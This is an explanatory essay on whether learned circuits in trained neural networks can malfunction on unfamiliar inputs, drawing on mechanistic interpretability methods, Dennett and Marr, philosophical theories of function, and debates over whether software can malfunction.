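# When learned circuits fail on unfamiliar inputs: malfunction, misfiring and prediction

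## Learned circuits and two ways to describe them

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, learn most of their behaviour from examples. Training produces internal parts that do recognisable tasks, such as copying earlier text or detecting an edge in a picture. These parts can produce wrong results on inputs unlike the examples, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what to call such a result. Some say the part has malfunctioned, as a heart or a thermostat can, while others say it has done what it always did and people merely dislike the outcome. The disagreement matters in practice because researchers who study the insides of networks hope to foresee failures, and how they describe a part affects which failures they will foresee.

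### What training does

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large network has billions of them. Programmers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers of calculation there are and how they connect, but not the weights, which start out random. An automated procedure then runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network does well on the examples, although the procedure never specified how it should do so.

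Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that parts of a trained network take on specialised roles that its programmers usually did not anticipate. They recommend studying such a network much as biologists study an organism. A learned component is any part of the network whose behaviour was set by training. It may be a single neuron (a unit that computes one number), an attention head, a direction in activation space (a particular pattern across many of the network's internal values), or a group of these.

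Attention heads belong to transformers, the architecture of most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe this vector as a stream that runs through all the layers, the "residual stream", which components read from and write to. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. At the current token it computes a query vector *q*, and for each token *j* up to and including the current one it computes a key vector *k_j* and a value vector *v_j*. The weight on token *j* is

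exp(*q*·*k_j*/√*d*) / Σ_i exp(*q*·*k_i*/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. These weights are positive and sum to one. The head averages the value vectors by these weights and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the current token's stream. Training sets the numbers that produce queries, keys and values, and with them which tokens a head draws on and what it passes along. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

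Components rarely produce a behaviour alone. Millière and Buckner treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph whose components together produce one behaviour. A circuit description is a researcher's hypothesis about which components form the circuit and what each does, and it can be wrong even when the network works well.

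### How researchers find out what a component does

Researchers can often read some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's internal values, but this does not show that the network uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, therefore intervene on the internal values to test whether the network uses the information.

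The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher removes a component's output, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average, and runs the network again. If performance on a task drops, the component contributed to it. It is harder to tell what the component contributed, because one neuron may help encode several concepts and one concept may be spread across many neurons, so ablating one component can affect several concepts at once.

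Activation patching is more specific. An activation is a value that a component computes on a particular input, and patching swaps in activations from another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. She then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" and gets "Berlin". Finally, she repeats the Germany run but replaces one component's activation with its value from the France run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps determine the answer. She can measure the movement by the probability of "Paris", or by the gap between the model's scores for the two cities. Repeating the test for every attention head gives her a candidate circuit.

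Ablation and patching show what a component does on the inputs the researcher chose. Any claim about what it does in general is an inference, and that inference is weakest for kinds of input nobody tried. Researchers also have some freedom in what they count as a component. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that neurons and attention heads often don't match meaningful roles, and they doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

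### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A network's training distribution is the range of inputs it was trained on, together with how often each kind occurred. An out-of-distribution input is one that is absent from this distribution or very rare in it. The boundary is sharp when a network is trained on a fixed list of sums, because anyone with the list can tell which sums are missing. It is vague for a model trained on a large part of the internet, since it is hard to know whether a given kind of sentence occurred a thousand times or never.

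Kästner and Crook describe a case from CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with their accompanying text online. Researchers stuck written labels on objects, and the model classified an apple labelled "phone", for example, as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed this weakness, and there are far too many possible images to test them all. They therefore propose to work out how the network's components operate and use that to predict what it will do in untested situations. The kind of description used matters a great deal for such predictions.

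### Predicting from purpose: the design stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three stances a chess player could take to predict a computer opponent's next move. With the physical stance, she would trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a reply, which is possible in principle but would take an enormous amount of work. With the intentional stance, she would treat the machine as having goals and information, and work out the most rational move. With the design stance, she would assume that each functional part of the machine will do its task, and work out what follows.

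Engineers reason in this third way when they read a wiring diagram and assume that every resistor and transistor performs its function. So does anyone who expects a typewriter's bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin. They make these predictions without considering the physical condition of the particular machine. In Dennett's later wording, quoted in the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one predicts that the object "will behave as it is designed to behave".

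Someone who takes the design stance assumes that every part does its task, and so cannot predict that one will fail. Dennett held that predicting a breakdown requires the physical stance, from which it is easy to see that a computer will do nothing if it is unplugged or full of flood water. He allowed one exception, a product designed to fail after a certain time. He therefore assigned the design stance to the person who redesigns a machine and the physical stance to the person who repairs it.

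In the same way, a purpose-based description of a learned component gives what the component is for, and one predicts by assuming that the component will do it. Nobody designed the component, and theories of function differ on whether training can give it a purpose. But Dennett thought the design stance could apply without a human designer. He used it for natural objects too, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage.

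### Predicting from steps: the algorithmic level

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that one must understand an information-processing device at three levels, using a supermarket cash register as his example. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers' expectations of a bill together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles, and returning an item cancels its price.

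The middle level covers how the register adds. It consists of a representation of the numbers and an algorithm that works on that representation. For example, a register might use ordinary decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device. Metal wheels, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the same algorithm.

A procedure-based description of a learned component lists the steps that the component carries out on its inputs, so it belongs at the middle level. Marr remarked that algorithms for the same task "fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio had used such differences to study how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use their first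 algorithm, and gave them their best evidence that it uses something close to their second. Both algorithms were for the same task, so a description of the task could not have distinguished them. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar strategy for neural networks, in which researchers map unexpected behaviour in edge cases and look for the signature of a particular algorithm.

### An invented example

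A hypothetical component receives two different numbers, written as decimal digits, and picks one. It was trained only on two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, and the desired answer was always the larger. The component compares the leftmost digits and picks the number whose digit is higher. If the digits are equal, it moves one place to the right and compares again. It is right on all 8,010 possible training pairs, counting each order separately.

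Given 9 and 10, it compares 9 with 1 and picks 9.

| Input | Prediction from "picks the larger number" | Prediction from "compares digits from the left" |
|---|---|---|
| 47 and 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 47 and 43 | 47 | 47 |
| 9 and 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 and 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 9 and 95 | 95 | none |

There are 810 ways to pair a one-digit number from 1 to 9 with a two-digit number. The procedure picks the smaller number in 360 of them and the larger in another 360. In the remaining 90, the first digits are equal, and the description does not specify what happens when one number runs out of digits. Someone with only the purpose-based description would expect all 810 answers to be correct, while someone who knew the procedure could list the 360 errors in advance. The result depends on how the numbers are written as well as on the steps. If 9 is written as 09, the same comparison picks 10.

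The purpose-based description is still useful within a limited range of inputs. McClamrock (1991) observes in *Marr's Three Levels* that calling a part an adder is an idealisation, which has to fit the part's real behaviour closely enough in some normal range of working conditions. An adder that overflows only on enormous numbers meets this condition, but one that overflows on anything above 7 probably does not. On two-digit numbers, "picks the larger number" is perfectly accurate and easier to use than the list of steps, but it doesn't specify where its range ends.

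A defender of purpose-based description could also object that the example uses the wrong purpose. "Picks the numeral that would come later in a dictionary" fits all 8,010 training pairs equally well, and it predicts 9. But the training pairs don't determine the procedure either. A component that first put a zero in front of any one-digit number and then compared from the left would behave identically throughout training and would pick 10. Finding out which procedure a network contains requires looking inside it or testing it on unfamiliar pairs.

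*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes a more general version of this point. It argues that to explain one precisely delimited mapping from inputs to outputs in one network, we can hardly ask for more than a causal account on which the network implements an algorithm. But not every true account of this kind is deeply explanatory, and the paper connects explanatory depth with generalization.

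The complete trace of the network's calculation on 9 and 10 is certain to describe correctly what the component does with that input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it always exists but is typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also can't help predict an error, because getting the trace requires running the network, which produces the answer.

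### Where the two kinds of description get confused

A purpose-based description, as in Dennett's design stance, corresponds most closely to the top of Marr's three levels, which covers what a device does and why. Matching Dennett's three stances to Marr's levels one to one is misleading here because it pairs the design stance with the algorithmic level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, emphasise that the top level concerns the environment outside the mechanism, which determines the computations the mechanism needs to perform "and may fail to perform". On this reading, "picks the larger number" provides a standard by which 9 is an error, whereas "compares digits from the left" only lets us predict that 9 will come out.

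The terms used for these levels can mislead. Marr called the top level "computational", which suggests the details of a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls this term confusing because the level concerns the goal of a system, such as sorting a list of names. Bechtel and Shagrir describe work at the algorithmic level as a search for "design principles", meaning patterns of organisation that produce the same result in different materials.

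Dennett's account also overlaps with Marr's middle level. He wrote that a chess player who knows the computer's program can predict its moves by following the program's instructions, and he counted this as the design stance. The same method predicts, without any physics, that the invented component will pick 9. But Dennett also claimed that only the physical stance can predict malfunction. So either picking 9 is not a malfunction, or the design stance can predict some malfunctions. Dennett's terms favour the first option, since he distinguished malfunctions from weaknesses of design. Much of the dispute is about whether the same verdict is right for trained networks.

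A part's purpose also depends on its surroundings, unlike the steps it carries out. In McClamrock's example, a carburettor valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Similarly, the digit-comparing component would be correct to pick 9 over 10 in a network that puts file names in alphabetical order. McClamrock objects that Marr's move from the top level to the middle one combines two separate changes, from a part's role in its context to its local properties, and from a coarse description to a finer one.

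Because of the second change, a network may have several correct procedure-based descriptions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, starting again after the highest number. Earlier analyses had found circuits that seemed to differ between networks, but the paper reports that they share one algorithm when described more abstractly. It places that algorithm at Marr's computational level, an example of how loosely researchers apply his scheme.

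They also disagree about the boundary between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Millière and Buckner hold that mechanistic interpretability targets the algorithmic level, whereas He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, judge that much of the existing work has addressed implementation. In their grammar example, the algorithmic claim is that a model first locates the subject of a sentence, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then does the same for the verb. The implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the distinction between the two levels is less clear in neural networks. A circuit description usually covers both, since it names particular components and gives the step that each carries out.

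### Two things that "the circuit breaks" can mean

When researchers say that a circuit breaks on some input, they may mean that part of the network gives a bad result, or that their description of the circuit no longer matches the network. With 9 and 10, the invented component gives a bad result, but the description of its steps is still correct.

A circuit description can also fail when the network answers correctly. Suppose that the network contains a further component, which checks whether one number has more digits than the other and, if so, overrides the digit comparison. This component has no effect on pairs of two-digit numbers, so a researcher who ablates it on those pairs sees no change, leaves it out of the description, and concludes that the network chooses only by comparing digits from the left. Given 9 and 10, the network correctly answers 10, but the description predicts 9.

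A researcher can show that a circuit description has failed by comparing its predictions with what the network and its components do. Showing that a component has failed also requires a standard for what it should have done, and the weights do not obviously provide one. Researchers can correct a description without changing the network, but a component that gives bad results may need retraining. Of the two, only the component could malfunction. When a circuit seems to break on new prompts, a wrong answer does not show whether the description or a component has failed, so researchers have to check whether the components still carry out the steps in the description.

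## Whether training gives a component a job it can fail at

A component can malfunction only if it is supposed to do something. A heart is supposed to pump blood and a trackpad is supposed to move a cursor, so both can fail, but a rock that wears away quickly has not failed at anything. Philosophers call what an item is supposed to do its function, and they disagree about where functions come from. A learned component might get a function from the intentions of the people who built the network, from the process that shaped it in training, or from what it contributes to the network now. The invented component that compares digits from the left is right on every pair of two-digit numbers, the only kind in its training, but it picks 9 over 10. Whether this error is a malfunction depends on which of these sources gives the component its function.

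### Intention, history and present contribution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a trackpad, whose function is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it to do that. A whole network can have this kind of function. If its developers wanted a program that picks the larger of any two numbers, then answering 9 when given 9 and 10 is an error. If they only meant it to compare two-digit numbers, they set no standard for 9 and 10. But they intended nothing for the digit-comparing component, because they did not know the network would contain one.

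Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, suggests treating deep networks as "teleofunctional mechanisms", systems defined by their purposes, and then working out what each part contributes to the purpose of the whole. The network's purpose would then set the standard for judging each component. But a wrong answer from the network does not show which component fell short. When the network picks 9, one could blame the digit comparison or the lack of another component that counts the digits first.

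On Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander's selected-effects theory, by contrast, an item's function is the effect for which past selection favoured items of its type. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) uses the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Striped zebras therefore left more offspring than stripeless ones, so this effect helps explain why zebras have stripes. Because an item's function depends on this history rather than on its present condition, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and the theory can count it as malfunctioning. Neander's 1991 definition mentions genotypes and natural selection, so it does not apply to neural networks as it stands. Millikan's broader theory also covers, for example, the selection of ideas that people copy from each other.

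In Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a part's causal-role function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. Researchers find such functions by dividing the system's work among its parts, as ablation and patching studies do. The digit-comparing component contributes to the network's capacity to pick the larger of two two-digit numbers. It does not help the network compare 9 and 10, but Cummins's account does not imply that it should.

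The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a causal-role function is something a part is actually disposed to do, a part that lacks the disposition also lacks the function. Garson gives the example of a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend. In this minimal sense of "function", the kneecap has changed but has not malfunctioned. Some defenders of causal roles accept this result and hold that biology does not need a notion of malfunction. Others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. On that definition, picking 9 would still be normal if most networks trained on the same pairs learned the same comparison.

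Past selection therefore seems to be the most promising source of a standard that applies to the component itself and that the component could fail to meet.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

The procedure that shifts the weights during training is usually gradient descent. At each step it changes every weight *w* by the rule

*w*_new = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the error on the current examples, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error rises as *w* rises, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The procedure does not try out several alternatives and keep the best one. It calculates a single change from the present weights. An evolutionary algorithm, by contrast, makes many slightly different networks, tests them and copies the most successful.

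Still, the component compares digits because comparing digits lowered the error. On Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, that would make comparing digits its function. He proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. Suppose that a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip conducts the current and continues because it does so, yet nobody would say that the grip's function is to conduct electricity. Wright conceded the point, and most later theorists require selection specifically.

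Millikan's theory also requires reproduction. It defines a thing's function as an effect that its ancestors produced, so only things that are in some sense reproductions can have functions (Roloff 2023, *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*). A component in a network that developers train once has no ancestors. One could count its earlier states as ancestors, but each state has a single successor and no rivals, so no variant reproduces more than another.

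Garson drops the requirement that traits reproduce. On his generalized theory, an activity is a trait's function if, within a population, it led the trait to reproduce more than its rivals or to last longer than they did. He calls lasting longer differential retention. Neurons do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this gives them new functions. He says the same of trial-and-error learning, as when an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one and keeps using the piercing cry.

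Training can retain weights because of their effects. Many training procedures include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.0001, a weight that makes no difference to the error falls to less than 1% of its original size after 50,000 steps, because 0.9999^50,000 is about 0.007. A weight that lowers the error does not fade this way, because the gradient pushes it back up as it shrinks.

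The population is harder to find. Garson requires one to answer the objection that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, even though withstanding erosion is not the function of their hardness. He first replied that the rocks do not affect each other's survival and so are not a population. Critics then imagined rocks that grind each other down in a pile, in a rockfall or in a tumbling machine. In his current definition, the members of a population must be of the same type, and one member's use of a common resource must affect the others' prospects by affecting their ability to use it. Two mice racing for the same food pellet form a population under this definition, but rocks in a tumbler do not.

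The successive versions of a single network in training do not form such a population, since each replaces the last and they never share anything. Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, but that selects whole networks rather than their components. The components inside one network are the most promising candidates for such a population. The attention heads in a layer, for example, are built alike, and each affects how the others develop. They share a limited amount of error to remove, much as animals share a limited food supply. Once one head has learned to compare digits, a second head could remove little more error by doing the same, so there is little pressure on it to learn that task.

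This analogy is better than one might expect, but it depends on how researchers divide up the network. They can count heads, neurons or directions in activation space, and each choice gives a different population. Garson defends his definition partly by arguing that such populations exist independently of anyone's interests, which is hard to maintain for a network. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that the same-type requirement fails even for organisms. Bourrat (2021), whose objections Garson answers, would let the rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. On that view, components could easily have functions, but a component that lost its function would have gone wrong only in the way an eroding rock does.

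In the SOPhiA conference abstract *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (2023), Roloff makes the further objection that retention explains only how one individual lasted, not how a trait spread. This objection applies directly to a network that developers train once, where the digit comparison arose and survived but did not spread.

Components can have functions even if we keep Millikan's requirement of reproduction. In her theory, a device whose function is to produce things of a certain sort can give its products "derived" functions. Brandon Conley applies this idea to connections in the brain, which could derive functions from the evolved mechanism that prunes them. Components could likewise derive functions from training software, which people copy and keep because it produces networks with low error. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes such a chain, in which evolution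 optimised a human, the human optimised gradient descent, and gradient descent optimised a language model.

Derivation seems safer because it does not require a population of components. But the standard it provides covers only the training examples, since the software's job is to reduce error on those, and 9 and 10 were not among them. Garson's theory has the same limitation, because a component's activity can have helped it persist only through what it did on inputs it received.

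### Millikan's theory applied to word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector that a program learns for a word, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* uses Millikan's theory of representation to analyse one algorithm that produces these vectors. A talk by Mallory, which Umeå University announced under the same title, concerns Word2Vec, an early algorithm that adjusts the vectors until they predict well which words occur near each other.

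In Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it. The representation means whatever had to be the case for the consumer to benefit from using it in the past. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped them when there was danger, so the splash means danger. It also directs them to dive, and Millikan calls representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. Mallory argues that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations that describe the contexts in which words appear. He also argues that they meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what the embeddings represent.

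If Mallory is right, the embedding for "Paris" can be wrong only about how people use the word, not about France. It might be wrong, for instance, if usage has shifted since the training text was written. A user who relies on the embedding for geography may get a false answer even though the embedding contains no error. But this analysis assumes that training supplies the kind of functions Millikan's theory needs. In the talk, Mallory discusses a related dispute over how far designers' intentions determine the functions of artefacts.

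### Can a part that lacks the capacity malfunction?

Suppose that training does select components. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argues that selected functions still leave no room for malfunction. Selection favours some variants of a trait over others. On soot-darkened trees, for example, it favoured peppered moths with dark wings, which hid them from birds. The type that selection favoured therefore includes only wings with the successful property. If only members of that type have the function, an item without the property has no function to fail at, whatever its ancestors were like. A heart that cannot pump would be a heart only in a loose sense, and the standard for pumping would not apply to it. Davies adds that we cannot explain the success by the narrow type and then assign the function to a broader one, because that would use one term in two senses.

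Suppose a memory fault alters one weight in the digit-comparing component, which then picks 47 over 52. Davies's view implies that the component no longer belongs to the type that training selected, so it has no job to fail at. This is odd, because most engineers would call such a case the clearest possible example of malfunction in a network.

Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that Davies's argument shows at most that an item must start out with the capacity to belong to the functional kind, not that it must keep it. A heart that stops pumping because of disease can therefore malfunction. To cover hearts that form badly from the beginning, she proposes two conditions for membership. The item must have a structure within a certain range, which she describes as a reasonable attempt at an item of that kind, and it must descend from an item that had such a structure, performed the function and was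 selected for doing so. In Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, a mutation in one gene typically causes a defect in the wall between the left and right sides of the heart. The result is similar enough to a working heart to count as a malfunctioning one, whereas a misplaced lump of tissue would not be a heart.

Sullivan-Bissett's first point fits the case of the altered weight well. The component could compare 47 and 52, lost the ability through damage, and so malfunctions. The case is less clear when developers train the network further on another task and the digit comparison fades. She notes that adults have lost the infant's instinct to suckle without any malfunction, and a component that later training has repurposed may be similar.

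The conditions for items that are faulty from the beginning are harder to apply to networks. For hearts, the acceptable range consists of small departures from the gene expression that produced working hearts, but a network has no genes. If the range depended on architecture alone, every attention head in a layer would count as a failed attempt at every other head's job. If it depended on having similar weights, it would exclude components that carry out the same steps with very different weights. The component in the original network also has no ancestor.

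Copies of a trained network are a better case. Companies copy the weights onto many machines and often round them to save memory. If rounding ruins the digit comparison in one copy, the faulty component still has almost the same weights as an ancestor that worked, so it could malfunction from its first day. Sullivan-Bissett's reply therefore succeeds for damaged components and bad copies. It does not make 9 over 10 a malfunction, because the component that gives this answer has lost no capacity and lacks none of its ancestors' abilities.

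### A sound detector in the wrong surroundings

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past its eyes. This gets it fed in its usual habitat, but it will also snap at a small dark pellet. In Millikan's theory, Normal conditions are the conditions one has to mention to explain how items of a type performed their function in the past. They need not be common. Very few sperm ever meet an ovum, but the presence of an ovum is a Normal condition for fertilising one. For the frog's detector, it is a Normal condition that the small dark thing is food. When the thing is a pellet, the detector fails to perform its function because this condition is missing, although nothing is wrong with the detector itself.

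A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may by contrast try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. Its detector is broken, because it no longer responds as the detectors of healthy frogs do. Millikan later thought that such cases are very rare and that most failures come from conditions that are not Normal. Garson similarly holds that an item dysfunctions when it "can't perform its most proximal function in its normal environment".

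The digit-comparing component is like the healthy frog. An explanation of why it picked the larger number throughout training has to mention that the two numerals always had the same number of digits. 9 and 10 don't meet this condition, so the component misfires. It runs the same procedure as in training, but the result no longer serves its function. The component with the altered weight is like the frog with brain damage, because it goes wrong on 47 and 52, which do meet the condition.

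The component's normal conditions differ from its training distribution. The pair 123 and 456 is as far outside its training as 9 and 10 are, but the two numerals have the same number of digits, and the component correctly picks 456. It also picks 45 over 3, even though these differ in length, because the first digit of 45 happens to be higher. To work out where the component is safe to use, we therefore have to explain why it succeeded in the past, and that requires knowing the steps it carries out.

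### Flies, or small dark moving things

The frog's detector may not be for finding food, however. Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot settle what it is for. If the small dark moving things in the frog's habitat were always flies, then snapping at small dark moving things was exactly as beneficial as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only the pumping is a function.

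This reply works for hearts, but it does not settle the frog's case, because both descriptions of the detector mention something that contributed to selection. The detector got the frog fed by responding to small dark moving things. Neander describes a longer causal chain, in which a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin and so raises its oxygen uptake. This lets the antelope move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture and becomes healthier. Selection favoured the gene because of this whole sequence, so several of its effects could count as its function.

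Philosophers therefore disagree about what the frog's detector represents. Millikan says it represents frog food, since the prey-catching system benefited only when food was there. Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog possessed. Nicholas Agar combines the two and proposes small, dark, moving food. If Neander is right, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual error, although the frog with brain damage still makes one.

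The same choice arises for the component. By Millikan's reasoning, its job is to pick the larger number, because its answers reduced the error only when it picked the larger number. By Neander's reasoning, its job is to pick the number with the higher digit at the first place where the two differ, because that is the only way it responds to size. Given 9 and 10, it picks 9, so it fails at the first job and succeeds at the second.

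Nothing in the training record determines which of these jobs the network has. Suppose that one developer worked out the desired answers by subtraction, and another by sorting the numerals as a dictionary would. Both would have got the same answers for the training pairs. With the same random starting weights and the same order of pairs, gradient descent would have produced identical networks. To say that 9 is an error in one network and correct in the other, one has to appeal to what the developers did or wanted. One could extend the selection history to include the subtraction, but then the developer's purpose would determine the network's job, which selection was meant to determine.

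### Mistakes without malfunction

Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function*, argue that mistakes are not a kind of malfunction. They define a malfunction as intrinsic damage, disease or breakdown that leaves a part unable to perform its function. An organism makes a mistake when it does something that threatens its ability to act effectively in its environment. They also recognise mere failures, which happen to an organism, as when an avalanche crushes it. Their main example of a mistake is a broody hen that sits on a golf ball. The hen is healthy, but hens cannot tell golf balls from eggs.

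Oderberg and colleagues disagree with Garson about what counts as a malfunction. On Garson's definition, a polar bear in the Sahara does not malfunction, because its body would still work in the Arctic. Oderberg and colleagues think the bear plainly does malfunction in an ordinary sense, since the heat makes its body break down. The digit-comparing component has not malfunctioned on either view, because processing 9 and 10 leaves its weights unchanged and it still compares 47 and 52 as well as it did before.

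Errors without damage can also occur on familiar inputs. John Matthewson and Paul Griffiths, whose classification Oderberg and colleagues discuss, describe water fleas that develop protective parts against predators that have since become scarce. The fleas are undamaged and their surroundings are not new to their species, but their development relied on imperfect information. If the component's training had included a few pairs like 9 and 10, but too few to change what it learned, its error on them would be of this sort.

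Like the hen, the component is undamaged and has no way to detect the difference that matters. But Oderberg and colleagues judge mistakes by the organism's welfare, and the hen's behaviour is a mistake because hens have chicks to raise and lives to sustain. They allow that parts of organisms, such as enzymes, can also make mistakes, provided they act on something. A network acts on its surroundings at most in the weak sense that its output changes something, and it has no evident health or survival that a wrong choice between 9 and 10 could threaten. Oderberg and colleagues note that nobody thinks salt has done anything wrong when it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with it. Unless developers or users give the network a purpose, picking 9 looks more like the salt's behaviour than the hen's.

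## The argument that software cannot malfunction, applied to trained networks

Suppose the developers of the digit-comparing network do give it a purpose, which is to pick the larger of any two numbers. Its answer of 9, when given 9 and 10, is then an error, but it may still not be a malfunction. A trained network is software, and Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that software cannot malfunction in the way a screwdriver or a car can. They argue that what people call a software malfunction is normally a mistake by the program's designer.

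### From specification to running program

Their argument starts with the stages of making a tool. A toolmaker begins with a specification (to turn screws), chooses a function that would satisfy it (rotation), designs an object to perform that function (a handle with a tip that fits the screw) and makes the object from suitable materials. She can go wrong at any stage, for instance by choosing to hit the screw, shaping the wrong tip or making the tool out of glass.

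Software needs an extra stage, because someone has to write the design in a programming language. Floridi and colleagues use the example of a program that computes factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The specification is to compute the factorial of a whole number. The algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. A programmer writes this in a language such as C, and a computer with enough memory runs it. If the designer had used addition instead of multiplication, the program would return 11 for an input of 4. This error would occur on every computer, whereas a stopped fan that lets the processor overheat makes only that computer fail.

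These two failures differ in whether they affect a type or a token. A type is a kind of thing, such as a camera model, and a token is one particular camera. For software, a token is one executable copy of the program. Mistakes in specification or design affect every token of the type, whereas physical faults affect tokens one at a time.

### Dysfunction, misfunction and the three theses

Floridi and colleagues divide malfunction into two kinds. One is dysfunction, which occurs when a token performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it starts the car less often than other motors of its type. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if other guns of its type miss as often. Nor does a ballpoint pen that writes badly because its whole type is badly designed.

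An artefact misfunctions if it can do its task but also has an undesirable side effect that comparable artefacts avoid. One model of film camera took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. A loud squeal counts as a misfunction in a petrol car, but exhaust fumes do not, because petrol cars cannot avoid producing them.

Three theses about software follow from these definitions.

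- A copy of a program cannot dysfunction. Apart from differences in hardware, it cannot be less reliable than other copies of the same program.
- A single copy cannot misfunction either, because no normal copies exist that lack its side effect. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name, boot.ini, as a file that the operating system needed to start. Thousands of computers would not start, but every copy of the update had this flaw.
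- A type of program can misfunction, but only by comparison with another program for the same task. If one word processor restarted whenever a user switched to a right-to-left language and indented the text, and a rival did not, the first would misfunction in this loose sense.

Floridi and colleagues trace even this last kind of failure to the design. They imagine a programmer who means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7 instead of 12. They hold that we should judge each copy of the program against addition, since that is what the program computes. By this standard 7 is right, and the faulty program "works correctly for the unintended design".

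The conclusion depends on which type one compares the copy with. The program that adds is extremely unreliable compared with programs for multiplying. Floridi and colleagues accept this kind of comparison for cameras. They say that if every camera of one model failed to take pictures, one could either call the model badly designed or say that it dysfunctions compared with cameras in general. They would have to explain why the same choice is not available for programs.

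### The reply from complexity

In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) reply more directly, by rejecting two presuppositions they find in the argument. The first, "self-containedness", is that software is a self-contained unit. The second, "complete control", is that the engineer fully controls a machine's behaviour through the software. If both were true, a failure could only come from the hardware or the engineer. De Haas and Houkes argue that software is now too complex for any technique to locate every fault in it reliably, and that many other people and programs help create and run it. Its performance can therefore vary, often in undesirable ways, without any hardware failure or design error. In a post with the same title, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

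Floridi and colleagues discuss one intermediary, the compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. If a faulty compiler ruins a correct program, they blame the compiler, which is itself software with a design. But this answer works only if one item is faulty, and sometimes the result is wrong even though every item meets its own specification.

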